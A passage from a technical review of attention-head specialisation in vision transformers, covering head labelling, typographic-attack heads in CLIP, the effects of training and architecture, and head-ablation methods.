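| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
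| Best random removal | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

This is the best evidence for the labels, because the heads were chosen based on their descriptions and the descriptions predicted the result. But the 25-point gain in the ViT-L is partly misleading, because a lucky choice of random heads could have produced 10 of those points.

The results for individual groups support the explanation. In the ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for land birds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for water birds on land, while accuracy for birds on their usual backgrounds changed by at most one point. In the ViT-H, accuracy for water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, which can happen when a model relies less on a background that was a helpful cue. Overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points in all three models.

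### Models without a text encoder

DINO and supervised ViTs have no text encoder, so their outputs do not lie in a space shared with text. Some newer architectures are also harder to decompose. Swin restricts attention to windows and progressively merges patches, and MaxViT mixes attention with convolutions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addressed both problems.

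Their decomposition program traces the model's computation backwards from the final representation. At each linear operation that computes a sum, it splits the result into separate terms, and it stops at nonlinear operations. This yields the direct contributions $c_i$ of heads and MLPs without a new derivation for each architecture.

They then learn a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to the representation $r$ that CLIP produces for the same image:

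$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, r\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The last term keeps each map close to a rotation. A map that stretched some directions and shrank others could make a minor part of a head's output the dominant one, and the head would then get the wrong label.

Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the maps on DeiT. Its classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class, so TextSpan can describe its components with class names directly. They compared the ten names TextSpan chose this way with the ten it chose after they mapped the components to CLIP. On average, 18.5% matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared one map and 15.5% without the rotation term. Ten random names out of 1,000 would match 1% of the time, so the maps preserve information. But more than four in five names changed, although some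 new ones were close in meaning. Text labels are therefore less reliable for heads in DeiT or DINO than for heads in CLIP.

Their results also count against giving each head a single role. Many components encoded the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet, and in Swin and MaxViT single components responded weakly to features that several of them encoded well together. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score every component on every feature. To define "pattern", for example, they collect phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern". They project both the component's contribution and the whole representation onto the space these phrases span, and the score is the correlation between the two. (The later study *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* uses captions for individual heads to examine how heads relate to one another.)

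They repeated the Waterbirds test on a version of the dataset from which they had removed backgrounds that already contained birds. In each model, they averaged out the ten components with the strongest link to location relative to birds:

| Model | Worst group, before → after | Average of groups, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% |
| CLIP | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% |
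| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% |
| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% |

The method thus finds components that carry background information in models trained without captions. These results are measured only against the intact model. The random removals in CLIP show why this is a weakness, since removing ten arbitrary components might also have produced some of the smaller gains.

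### Specialisation inside a head

A head's output can vary in dozens of directions, which a single label for the whole head doesn't distinguish. Basile and colleagues looked for specialisation in a head's principal components, the directions along which its output varies most over a set of images. They computed these components from 80,000 ImageNet photographs for five large models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. One component typically explained around half of a head's variance in the first layers, but around a tenth in the last layers.

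Researchers tested whether the labels come from the first component by describing each of the 64 late heads of a CLIP ViT-L twice, once with TextSpan and once using the first component alone. They scored the similarity of the two descriptions in standard deviations above what unrelated sentences would give. The letters head, head 8 in layer 22, scored 4.93, with almost the same list both times. Only 14 of the 64 heads scored above 2. The head labelled "colours" scored 0.58, although its TextSpan list looks coherent. A single component therefore captures the specialisation of some heads, but not most. Even where the label fits the first component well, that component usually accounts for a small share of a late head's output.

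Basile and colleagues then tested how much of the sum is needed for classification. They kept the direct contributions of 5% of the heads, about 19 out of 384, and set the rest of the sum to zero. On average over ten datasets, keeping 19 random heads gave 33% accuracy. Keeping the 19 whose contributions correlated best with the full output gave 71%, slightly more than the intact model's 70%. The other heads still ran and supplied these 19 with their inputs, so a model with only 19 working heads would do far worse.

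Their method, ResiDual, gives every principal component $\phi_n$ of a head its own weight $\lambda_n$:

$$a' = \sum_n \lambda_n\,\big(\phi_n\cdot(a-\bar a)\big)\,\phi_n$$

where $\bar a$ is the head's average output. The components come from ImageNet and stay fixed. Training on labelled images from the target dataset adjusts only the weights, which can amplify useful directions and suppress the others. For the same CLIP model and the same ten datasets, the average results were:

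| What training adjusts | Learned numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70% |
| One weight per head | 384 | 84% |
| Weights for the main components of each head | 13,200 | 91% |
| Weights for all components of heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 92% |
| A full linear map applied to the final output | 590,000 | 91% |

Weighting components works better than weighting whole heads, which may be because a single head mixes directions that help with a task and directions that hurt. The comparison doesn't prove this, since having more adjustable numbers would also improve results. The comparison with the linear map is more informative because the linear map has 14 times as many learned numbers as ResiDual, yet it reached only 75% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, while ResiDual reached 86%. This suggests that some information about digits is easier to recover from the separate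 heads than from their sum, where other contributions obscure it.

These gains show what information the heads' outputs contain, not how the original model uses it. The intact model reached only 41% on SVHN, so it evidently did not use that information well.

### Heads that carry written text

Typographic attacks fool CLIP by putting misleading words in an image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this weakness to a small number of heads that carry information about written text to the class token.

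They first trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of five CLIP models, using photographs with an added word. Probes for the object became gradually more accurate with depth. Probes for the word did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99% accuracy. Attention layers added most of the information, and MLPs tended to make it harder to decode.

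To find the responsible heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by what share of the class token's attention to patches fell on the text. A few heads in the second half of the network scored far above the rest. Because the text was always in the same place, a positional head that attends to the bottom of every image would also score well. To guard against this, they next tested the heads on attacked images with text in random places. They went down the ranking and switched off one head after another, setting what it writes to the class token to zero and letting later layers recompute. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

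The procedure selected 8 heads in the ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in the larger models. On 100 ImageNet classes, with and without added words, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Attacked images, before → after | Ordinary images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
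| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

Accuracy also improves on real photographs of objects with handwritten notes. On one set of 180 such images, the ViT-B gained 31 points, reaching 85.0%. The largest loss on ordinary images was 1.7 points, when the ViT-L classified types of aircraft. The loss was much larger for reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, the ViT-B fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. This drop is also evidence for the label, because heads that carry text should matter for reading and hardly at all for recognising objects.

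In all five models, detecting and blurring text in the image gave higher accuracy on attacked images than switching off heads did, for example 79.6% against 68.8% in the ViT-G. Switching off heads also protects only the class token, so a vision-language system that uses the patch tokens can still read the word.

In the ViT-B, the head that attends most to text (head 5 in layer 6) shifts its attention from the class token to the patches when an image contains writing. Attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues forced the selected heads to put a larger share of their attention on the class token, and more effective when the share was smaller. The class token seems to serve as an attention sink for these heads when an image contains no text.

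Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that the attention score shows where a head attends but not what information it takes from there. They break each head's output into sparse features, with a separate encoder for each head. Text features respond to images that share little except the writing, whereas object features respond to images that look alike. They also estimate whether more attention to the text would strengthen the feature, which takes account of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Moving the identified heads' attention from the patches to the class token improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%. In a variant, they intervene on a head only if its output is larger than usual for an image without text, which almost eliminates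 the loss on ordinary images.

The objection applies more to Hufe and colleagues' ranking than to their conclusion, because their final selection depended on how accuracy changed. Both studies support the claim that a limited set of heads carries most of the harmful text signal.

### Heads that work through later layers

TextSpan labels for the ViT-L cover only the last four layers, which contain 64 of its 384 heads. Labeling the other 320 would be easy but would reveal little, because their direct contributions hardly affect the output.

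The text-reading head in layer 6 of the ViT-B also lies outside the last four layers. Hufe and colleagues could find it because they looked for attention to text and recomputed the later layers when they switched heads off. A ranking by direct contribution alone might have missed it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their decomposition could in principle include what one component contributes through another, but leave this to future work. The number of terms grows quickly. A ViT-L has more than 70,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and an early head can change both where a later head attends and what it reads there.

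## How training and architecture change which types appear

Two ViT-B/16 models with the same layers can have either only global heads in their last layers or a mixture of local and global ones, depending on how they were trained. Changing which patches a head can attend to, or adding a term to the training loss, also changes the heads. Comparing models that differ in these ways shows which types are typical of ViTs in general and offers a way to test whether specialised heads improve a model.

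### Local and global heads by depth

The first measurements came from supervised models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) found both local and global heads in the lowest layers of the original ViT, and longer attention distances in higher layers. Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in the early layers of a well-trained supervised ViT, but only global heads in the later layers. A convolutional network also covers larger areas of the image with depth, but its early layers use only local information.

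Walmer and colleagues measured the attention distance of every head in their six ViT-B/16 models and found that the second half of this picture depends on training:

| Training | First layers | Around layers 3–6 | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CLIP, DINO, MoCo | More global heads | Distance falls | Distance rises again, and all heads are global |
| MAE, BEiT | More global heads | Distance falls | Distance stays lower, with local and global heads |

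Even in the supervised model, attention starts wide, narrows and then widens again instead of widening steadily. Walmer and colleagues note that this conflicts with Raghu and colleagues' account. In the DINO models, some heads in layers 1 to 3 attend to patches in a loose grid. Walmer and colleagues suggest that these heads sparsely sample the whole image, which would be especially useful with 8-pixel patches because the model then has 784 patch tokens to process.

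The curves had much the same shape within each family of methods across 20 models, from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge and with patches of 8 to 32 pixels, so training method seems to matter more than size. But Walmer and colleagues used publicly released models, which differ in more than their training objective. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, the supervised model on ImageNet-21k, and the other four on the smaller ImageNet-1k without labels. The contrast between DINO and MoCo on one side and MAE and BEiT on the other is the most reliable, because all four were trained on the same photographs, although the methods altered them in different ways.

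Attention distance doesn't measure how focused attention is, so heads that behave quite differently can both count as global. For example, late heads count as global both in the supervised model, where they attend to a few scattered sinks, and in DINO, where they attend to the main object.

### Why masked models keep local heads

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to the training objectives. Contrastive training compares whole images, so the last layers can discard local detail as long as the summary of the image is right. Masked training requires the network to predict the contents of particular patches. If a patch of a striped shirt is missing, the best evidence is usually in the patches next to it.

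How images are masked during training also affects attention distance. Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, trained several versions of SimMIM, varying the share of the image hidden and the size of the hidden patches. For each version, they calculated the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Attention distance was short when this average was between about 10 and 20 pixels, and the models in that range also did best on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The experiment used the windowed Swin architecture, so the exact range may not apply to a plain ViT.

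*Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it changed only the masking of face images. Completely hiding one randomly chosen facial region made the heads in a layer differ more from one another, while hiding the same proportion of every region made them more alike. Knowing only that a model was trained with masking is therefore not enough to predict its heads precisely.

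*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives the contrast mathematically by analyzing how attention changes during training. Under an assumed distribution of images, MAE produces diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

### How alike the heads become

A layer can waste its heads if they all do the same thing. Xie and colleagues measured this by comparing the attention of two heads, $h$ and $g$, from the same token $i$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

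$$D_i(h,g) = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\ln\frac{A^h_{ij}}{A^g_{ij}}$$

The divergence between two heads' attention distributions is zero if the heads attend identically and grows as they differ. In a ViT-B trained with SimMIM, this divergence was large in every layer. In a supervised model (DeiT) and a contrastive one (MoCo), it shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last three layers. The entropy of the attention distributions showed a similar pattern. Most late heads in DeiT and MoCo spread their attention broadly, whereas SimMIM had both focused and broad heads at every depth.

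Park and colleagues looked at a second kind of sameness, between the query patches of a single head. They treated the query patch $q$ and the attended patch $k$ as random variables and computed their normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy. The value is 0 if every patch attends to the same places and 1 if every patch attends only to itself. The four-patch map in the earlier example, with two separate pairs, has a value of ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

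In the later layers, MoCo scored much lower than SimMIM. Its attention maps for two query patches in quite different places were almost identical, and both showed the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues report similar behaviour in DINO and the opposite in MAE and BEiT.

If a head selects patches rather than grouping them, every patch should use the same attention weights. The weighted sum of values is then also the same, so the head adds the same vector to every patch. Park and colleagues observed almost exactly this in the last layer of MoCo, where attention moved all 196 patch tokens of an image in the same direction. The shift differed between images, so it helps to tell images apart but not patches within an image.

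The claim that contrastive heads become nearly identical may be compatible with the face, figure and background heads that Yamamoto and colleagues found in DINO, although the two seem to conflict. Attention maps are usually scaled to their brightest point for display, which emphasises small differences between peaks, while KL divergence compares all of the attention. Two heads that spread most of their attention over the same large region can still peak in different places. Yamamoto and colleagues also used only the class token's attention and left out the last layers of their deeper networks.

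### Whether diversity improves performance

Contrastive models do better when a linear classifier is trained on their frozen features, while masked models do better after fine-tuning, at large model sizes, and in tasks such as object detection that need detail about each location. Park and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of contrastive models to their uniform attention. One sign of this uniformity is that moving from ViT-Small to ViT-Base, which doubles the number of heads, made the heads' outputs more diverse under masked training but hardly changed their diversity under contrastive training.

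They also report two interventions. Restricting attention to nearby patches lowered accuracy with a linear classifier but raised it after fine-tuning. Training on a weighted sum of the contrastive and masked losses beat either loss alone on both measures. The first result is evidence that how far attention reaches affects accuracy, but not that differences between heads do. The second doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because changing the loss affects everything the network learns.

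Xie and colleagues tried to test the effect of diversity directly by discarding the last layers of a pretrained model before fine-tuning it. Without its last two to eight layers, a supervised SwinV2-B did better at locating people's joints and about equally well at estimating depth. The masked model did not benefit. They concluded that the loss of diversity among late heads harms performance.

However, removing a layer removes its MLP and features as well as its heads. The last layers of a supervised model prepare it to classify ImageNet images, which helps little with locating an elbow, however diverse the heads are. Xie and colleagues also measured the loss of diversity in a ViT-B but removed layers from a SwinV2-B. A better test would keep every layer and change only how similar the heads are.

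### Full attention and separate windows

Architecture can change the heads even when the training method stays the same. Full attention takes a lot of compute for large images. An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each head computes almost 17 million query-key scores. Some encoders therefore split the patches into separate windows and let each patch attend only to patches in its own window.

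He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, compared attention heads in image encoders with full and windowed attention. They trained the encoders from scratch on the same data, each with 32 layers of 16 heads and connected to the same small language model. One encoder used full attention in every layer. Another used windows of 64 patches in 28 layers and full attention in the remaining four. Some heads in the full-attention encoder favoured objects and others the background, while the windowed encoder's attention maps looked more alike and showed the grid of window boundaries.

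To measure the split, they added up the attention each patch receives from all the others and asked how well this total separates object patches from background patches:

$$r_h(j)=\sum_i A^h_{ij}, \qquad a_h = \Pr\big(r_h(\text{object}) > r_h(\text{background})\big), \qquad \mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(a_h,\,1-a_h)$$

The probability $a_h$ is the chance that a head favours a random object patch over a random background patch in the same image, with ties counted as half. A head scores 1 if it always favours objects or always favours background, and 0.5 if it favours neither. The SHS-Index (semantic head specialisation) is the average score over images, layers and heads. It was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with windowed attention.

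They then changed the 28 layers one step at a time to find out what causes the gap:

- A sliding window, centred on each patch, replaced the separate windows and let information cross their boundaries.
- Listing the patches row by row, in small blocks, replaced an order designed for separate windows, in which consecutive patches could lie far apart in the image.
- A "sink bias", one learned number per head in the denominator of the softmax, let a head leave part of its attention unassigned.

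The table shows the index and the average score on 20 image tasks, such as answering questions about documents, after 8,000 training steps:

| Attention in the 28 layers | Index without → with sink bias | Score without → with sink bias |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.577 → 0.579 | 37.35 → 37.94 |
| Sliding window, original order | 0.588 → 0.597 | 38.09 → 39.13 |
| Sliding window, row order | 0.600 → 0.598 | 38.80 → 40.14 |
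| Full attention | 0.606 → 0.611 | 40.92 → 39.95 |

The index also separated 16 published encoders by attention type. The eleven with full attention, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, scored 0.610 to 0.648, and the five with windowed attention scored 0.584 to 0.586. The windowed encoders are not very varied, because four of them use the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design and the fifth has the same dimensions.

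The index has two weaknesses. The first is that part of the gap follows from arithmetic. Each patch's attention weights sum to 1, so without a sink bias the patches in a window receive an average of 1 each, whether the window shows only a dog or only grass. A head that attends within separate windows therefore cannot move attention from background windows to object windows, even if its query-key scores separate the two perfectly. The lower index shows that windows prevent this kind of selection, but not that the heads can no longer distinguish objects from background.

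The second weakness is that chance alone gives a score above 0.5, because the index counts a preference in either direction on each image. If received attention varied randomly from patch to patch, an image with 50 object patches and 200 background patches would score about 0.54 on average. Real attention maps vary smoothly, which would raise the chance score further. An index of 0.6 is therefore a modest preference. Shifting the object masks to random positions and recomputing the index would give a chance score to compare it with.

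Full attention does not divide the heads more evenly between the two roles either. In layers 9 to 21, 78% of heads with full attention favoured objects, compared with 73% of heads with separate windows.

### Cause or accompaniment

Across the eight configurations in the table, the index and the score correlated at 0.88. He and colleagues present this as a way to compare designs and explicitly not as evidence of cause. Several of their results suggest this caution is justified.

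The model with the highest index did not have the highest score. Adding a sink bias to full attention raised the index but lowered the score by about one point. He and colleagues suggest that full-attention heads already form their own sinks, and that the extra one pushes too many of them towards objects. With a sliding window in row order, adding the sink bias slightly lowered the index and raised the score by 1.3 points. During training, the full-attention model's index fell from 0.627 to 0.606 between steps 2,000 and 8,000, while its score rose from 21.5 to 40.9.

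Removing heads also failed to single out the specialised ones. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of the eight heads with the highest index by their averages, performance over 23 tests dropped by 1.25 points, compared with 1.07 points for the eight heads with the lowest index. Removing both sets together lowered performance by 13 to 17 points on three tests that require close inspection of an image. They conclude that specialisation works as a collective property. But the damage could equally come from losing so many heads at once, and only a comparison with 16 other heads could distinguish these explanations.

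Attention distance predicted the scores almost as well as the index did, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.86. Attending over longer distances could therefore both improve performance and strengthen the split between object and background heads, without the split contributing to performance. The evidence is also limited, since each configuration had only one training run and the correlation dropped to 0.67 after 10,000 steps.

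A hybrid called Ariadne, which alternates between row and column order and includes the sink bias, scored 40.40, about half a point below full attention. It used 6.5 times less computation for attention at 896 by 896 pixels. This shows that the three changes help when combined, whatever the reason.

### Training heads to cover different regions

In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) came closer to manipulating specialisation directly. They added two losses to the training of DINOv2, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student. The added losses link particular heads to particular regions of the image.

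For each training image, they draw a random box and find the 5 of the student's 16 last-layer heads that attend most to the area inside it. They set the outputs of the other 11 heads to zero and multiply those of the selected heads by 16/5 to compensate. The student sees the whole image but can use only these five heads in its last attention layer, while the teacher sees only the contents of the box. The "inside-focus" loss is the cross-entropy between their outputs:

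$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = -\,P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{crop})\cdot \log P_{\text{student}}(\text{image, heads attending inside the box})$$

In the "outside-focus" loss, the teacher instead receives the image with the box masked out, and the student uses the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box. Neither loss needs labels or object outlines. In the main experiment, each loss replaced 5% of DINOv2's usual image-level loss in a ViT-L/16 with registers, trained from scratch on ImageNet.

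In the original model, the average attention maps of the last-layer heads were concentrated around the centre of the image. With the inside-focus loss, different heads attended more to different parts of the image. The outside-focus loss produced some heads that attended little to the centre, and combining the two losses produced both kinds, along with some broader heads. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, several heads of the model trained with both losses each attended mainly to one doughnut, and another attended to the box rather than the doughnuts.

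Entropy measurements confirm the change. On a scale where even attention scores 1, the average entropy of a single head fell from 0.884 to 0.749, equivalent to attending evenly to about 52 of the 196 patches instead of 106. The entropy of the heads' averaged map hardly moved, from 0.927 to 0.917, so each head became narrower but together they still covered nearly the whole image. The difference between the two entropies, which would be zero if all heads had the same map, grew about fourfold.

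The average maps imply that these heads are at least partly positional, because each favours a region of the image. Offset heads instead favour a direction from the query patch. The doughnut example suggests that these heads also respond to objects within their region. Moving an object across the image and checking whether a different head starts attending to it would show how location and content combine.

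| Measure | DINOv2 | Inside only | Outside only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ImageNet (mean IoU) | 63.7 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (mean IoU) | 58.1 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 60.7 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 (CorLoc) | 58.6 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 61.6 |
| Object discovery, COCO (CorLoc) | 45.4 | 45.7 | 35.1 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet classification, nearest neighbours | 81.7% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

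The combination also improved segmentation in base and giant models, but only by about one point in the base model. For retrieval, Nozawa and colleagues drew a box around one object in a photograph, kept only the heads that attend to it, and searched for other images with the same kind of object. Precision among the first 100 results rose from 55.2% to 55.9% on COCO and from 74.2% to 75.8% on PASCAL VOC. In searches using the normal output of all heads, the new model was slightly worse than the original on both datasets.

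The losses very probably caused the gains, since they were the only deliberate change. It is less certain that they did so by making the heads specialise. Used alone, the inside-focus loss spread the heads over the image but left segmentation almost unchanged and made object discovery worse on PASCAL VOC, so spreading the heads is evidently not enough to produce the gains.

The segmentation score is also computed from the average attention map, so it improves whenever that map fits objects better, even if the patch tokens contain no new information. When Nozawa and colleagues trained a linear classifier to segment images from the model's features, the combined model did slightly better than the original on one of three datasets and slightly worse on the other two. The retrieval gain is the one most plausibly caused by specialisation, because the retrieval procedure relies on picking out heads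 by region, but the losses train the model for nearly the same procedure.

Without registers, the inside-focus loss alone raised the ImageNet segmentation score from 51.9 to 61.0, and the outside-focus loss alone raised it to 64.1. Adding registers to the original model, with neither loss, raised it to 63.7. Part of the losses' benefit may therefore come from reducing artefact patches, as registers do. Training with the same crops and masks but randomly selected heads would isolate the effect of specialisation.

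### Which types recur and which depend on the recipe

Offset heads and other local heads in the early layers are the most consistent finding, since they appeared in all 20 models that Walmer and colleagues examined. All 20 also had some heads that separated foreground from background by the middle layers. These models predate DINOv2, so the results are stronger evidence about ViTs trained on photographs up to about 2022 than about current encoders.

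The late layers vary much more:

| Feature of the late layers | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Local heads alongside global ones | Masked training (MAE, BEiT, SimMIM) |
| Similar object-shaped maps for every query patch | Contrastive training (MoCo, DINO) |
| Sparse repeating patterns | Supervised training and CLIP |
| Heads that divide the image by region | DINOv2 with both focus losses |
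| A weaker split between object and background heads | Encoders with separate windows |

Patch size can matter more than training method. With 32-pixel patches, the sparse repeating patterns are weaker in both supervised models and CLIP, and the average maps of CLIP ViT-B/32 instead show central blobs like those of DINO. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a sign of overfitting, because a model with 32-pixel patches has only a quarter as many patch tokens as one with 16-pixel patches. Another explanation comes from later research on artefact patches. Artefacts tend to form where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, and a 7 by 7 grid of large patches contains fewer such places than a 14 by 14 grid.

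## What removing heads shows about their function

Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly, and two of its heads, A and B, can each do the same job. Removing either head alone leaves accuracy at 80%, but removing both lowers it to 60%. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both look useless, although together they account for 20 percentage points of accuracy.

Other relations between two heads can lead to the same 60%:

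| Relation | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the job | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Separate jobs | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Each needs the other | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B erases part of what A writes | 60% | 85% | 60% |

Adding up the losses from single removals gives 0 points for heads that duplicate each other, 20 for heads with separate jobs and 40 for heads that need each other. The joint loss is 20 points each time. Write $L(S)$ for the accuracy a model loses without the heads in $S$. The interaction between A and B is

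$$I(A,B) = L(\{A,B\}) - L(\{A\}) - L(\{B\})$$

which is 20, 0 and −20 in these three cases. It is 5 when B erases part of A's output, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that two heads are duplicates.

Testing every combination is impractical, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Removing random sets of heads takes less computation. If each head has a one-in-four chance of removal, removing A lowers the score by 20 points whenever B is also missing. The average drop is 5 points, which a large number of trials can detect. Yang and colleagues used random removals of this kind on video transformers.

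### Scoring one head at a time

Li and colleagues removed each of a model's 144 heads in turn and gave it four scores. Two of them compare the class probabilities of the intact model, $P$, with those after the removal of head $h$, $P_{-h}$:

$$I_{\text{prob}} = P(y) - P_{-h}(y), \qquad I_{\text{JS}} = \mathrm{JS}(P, P_{-h})$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average:

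$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

This score runs from 0 for identical predictions to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for predictions with no class in common. The other two scores are cosine distances that measure the change in the output of the head's own layer.

Only $I_{\text{prob}}$ can be negative. If a head raises the probability of the correct class on half of the images and lowers it equally on the other half, its average $I_{\text{prob}}$ is zero, but its divergence is not.

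Two heads in the first layer stood out on both comparisons of predictions. In head 9, the class token attends to itself, and much of the head's apparent importance probably arises because ablation deletes a constant that the network relies on. In head 4, every patch attends to itself. A patch that attends only to itself receives $W_O W_V x_i$, so head 4 applies the same linear map to every patch and moves no information between patches. The residual stream already carries each patch's details past the head, which weakens Li and colleagues' argument that this pattern is reasonable in a low layer because the model should not overlook any details there. Head 4's importance shows that later layers depend on the transformed copy, or perhaps only on its average, which zero ablation also deletes.

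Heads with similar attention maps can differ greatly in importance. Li and colleagues searched for heads that resembled head 4 and found others in which each patch attends mainly to itself. These heads showed this pattern more weakly and less consistently across images, and the effect of removing them did not stand out.

The search relied on a layout of attention maps where heads with fixed patterns form tight clusters and heads that depend on the image scatter. Because the raw maps between patches did not separate clearly, Li and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of each map's 38,416 weights, about two per patch, and compressed the result with a small neural network. This works well for a head that attends to one neighbouring patch. But if a head's attention is diffuse, tiny differences determine which weights are in the top 1%, so the head can scatter even if its full map hardly changes.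 Scattering is therefore weaker evidence of dependence on content than clustering is of a fixed pattern.

Removing the second-layer head that attends to the patch above barely changed the predictions. The clusters also show that this layer has four such heads, one each for the patch above, below, to the left and to the right, and that the third layer has the same four. The third-layer head that attends to the patch above may be compensating for the missing one. But Li and colleagues removed only one head at a time, so it is also possible that the classifier doesn't need this information.

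Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which misled one of the experts who tried their software. For a photograph of a macaw, three attention heads had large individual effects, and the expert at first thought only those three mattered.

### Separating foreground from background

A change in accuracy doesn't show which part of the image a head's contribution depends on. In *CIGMA* (2026), Maliha and Hougen try to find out by hiding parts of the image as well as removing heads. They take correctly classified images and learn a 32 by 32 foreground mask for each one. They adjust the mask so that replacing everything outside it with the image's average colour changes the prediction as little as possible, with penalties for large or ragged masks. The 35% of the image with the highest mask values counts as foreground.

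They then compare the original prediction $q$ with the predictions for the image without its foreground, $q_{-F}$, and without its background, $q_{-B}$:

$$\mathrm{FIG}=\mathrm{JS}(q,q_{-F}),\qquad \mathrm{BIG}=\mathrm{JS}(q,q_{-B}),\qquad \mathrm{BIR}=\frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG}+\mathrm{BIG}}$$

FIG and BIG stand for foreground and background information gain, and BIR for background influence ratio. If FIG is 0.40 and BIG is 0.10, BIR is 0.2. A BIR above 0.5 means that hiding the background changes the prediction more than hiding the foreground does.

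The ratio describes the whole model. A head's own score is the average fall in BIG over $N$ images when the researchers set that head to zero:

$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{BIG}_i-\mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)}\big)$$

Maliha and Hougen remove the 16 heads with the highest scores. The ranking is fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between runs on different random sets of images.

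However, the score ignores the foreground. Suppose a model has the values above, and removing either of two heads lowers BIG from 0.10 to 0.04, so both heads score 0.06. Removing head X leaves FIG at 0.40, and the ratio falls to 0.09. Removing head Y lowers FIG to 0.16, and the ratio stays at 0.20. Head X mainly carries background information, while head Y carries information about the whole image. Ranking heads by the change in the ratio would distinguish them.

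The masks are a more serious problem. The program that learns them minimises the effect of hiding everything outside the mask. BIG measures nearly the same effect, so a low ratio partly results from how the masks are made. The mask also marks the region the model relies on, which may not be the object. If a model recognises gulls by the sea around them, the mask will cover the sea, and the sea will count as foreground. Outlines drawn by people would avoid both problems.

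Removing the selected heads improved accuracy on images with misleading cues. Maliha and Hougen tested InternVL2-26B, which connects an image encoder to a language model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.9% to 86.2% on Waterbirds, and from 62.4% to 84.7% on recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits. MDP, a pruning method designed to make vision models faster, reached 71.1% and 64.6%. This comparison doesn't show what removing 16 random heads would do. Maliha and Hougen also score every head in what they call the backbone, which may include the language model, so the result may not be about the image encoder alone.

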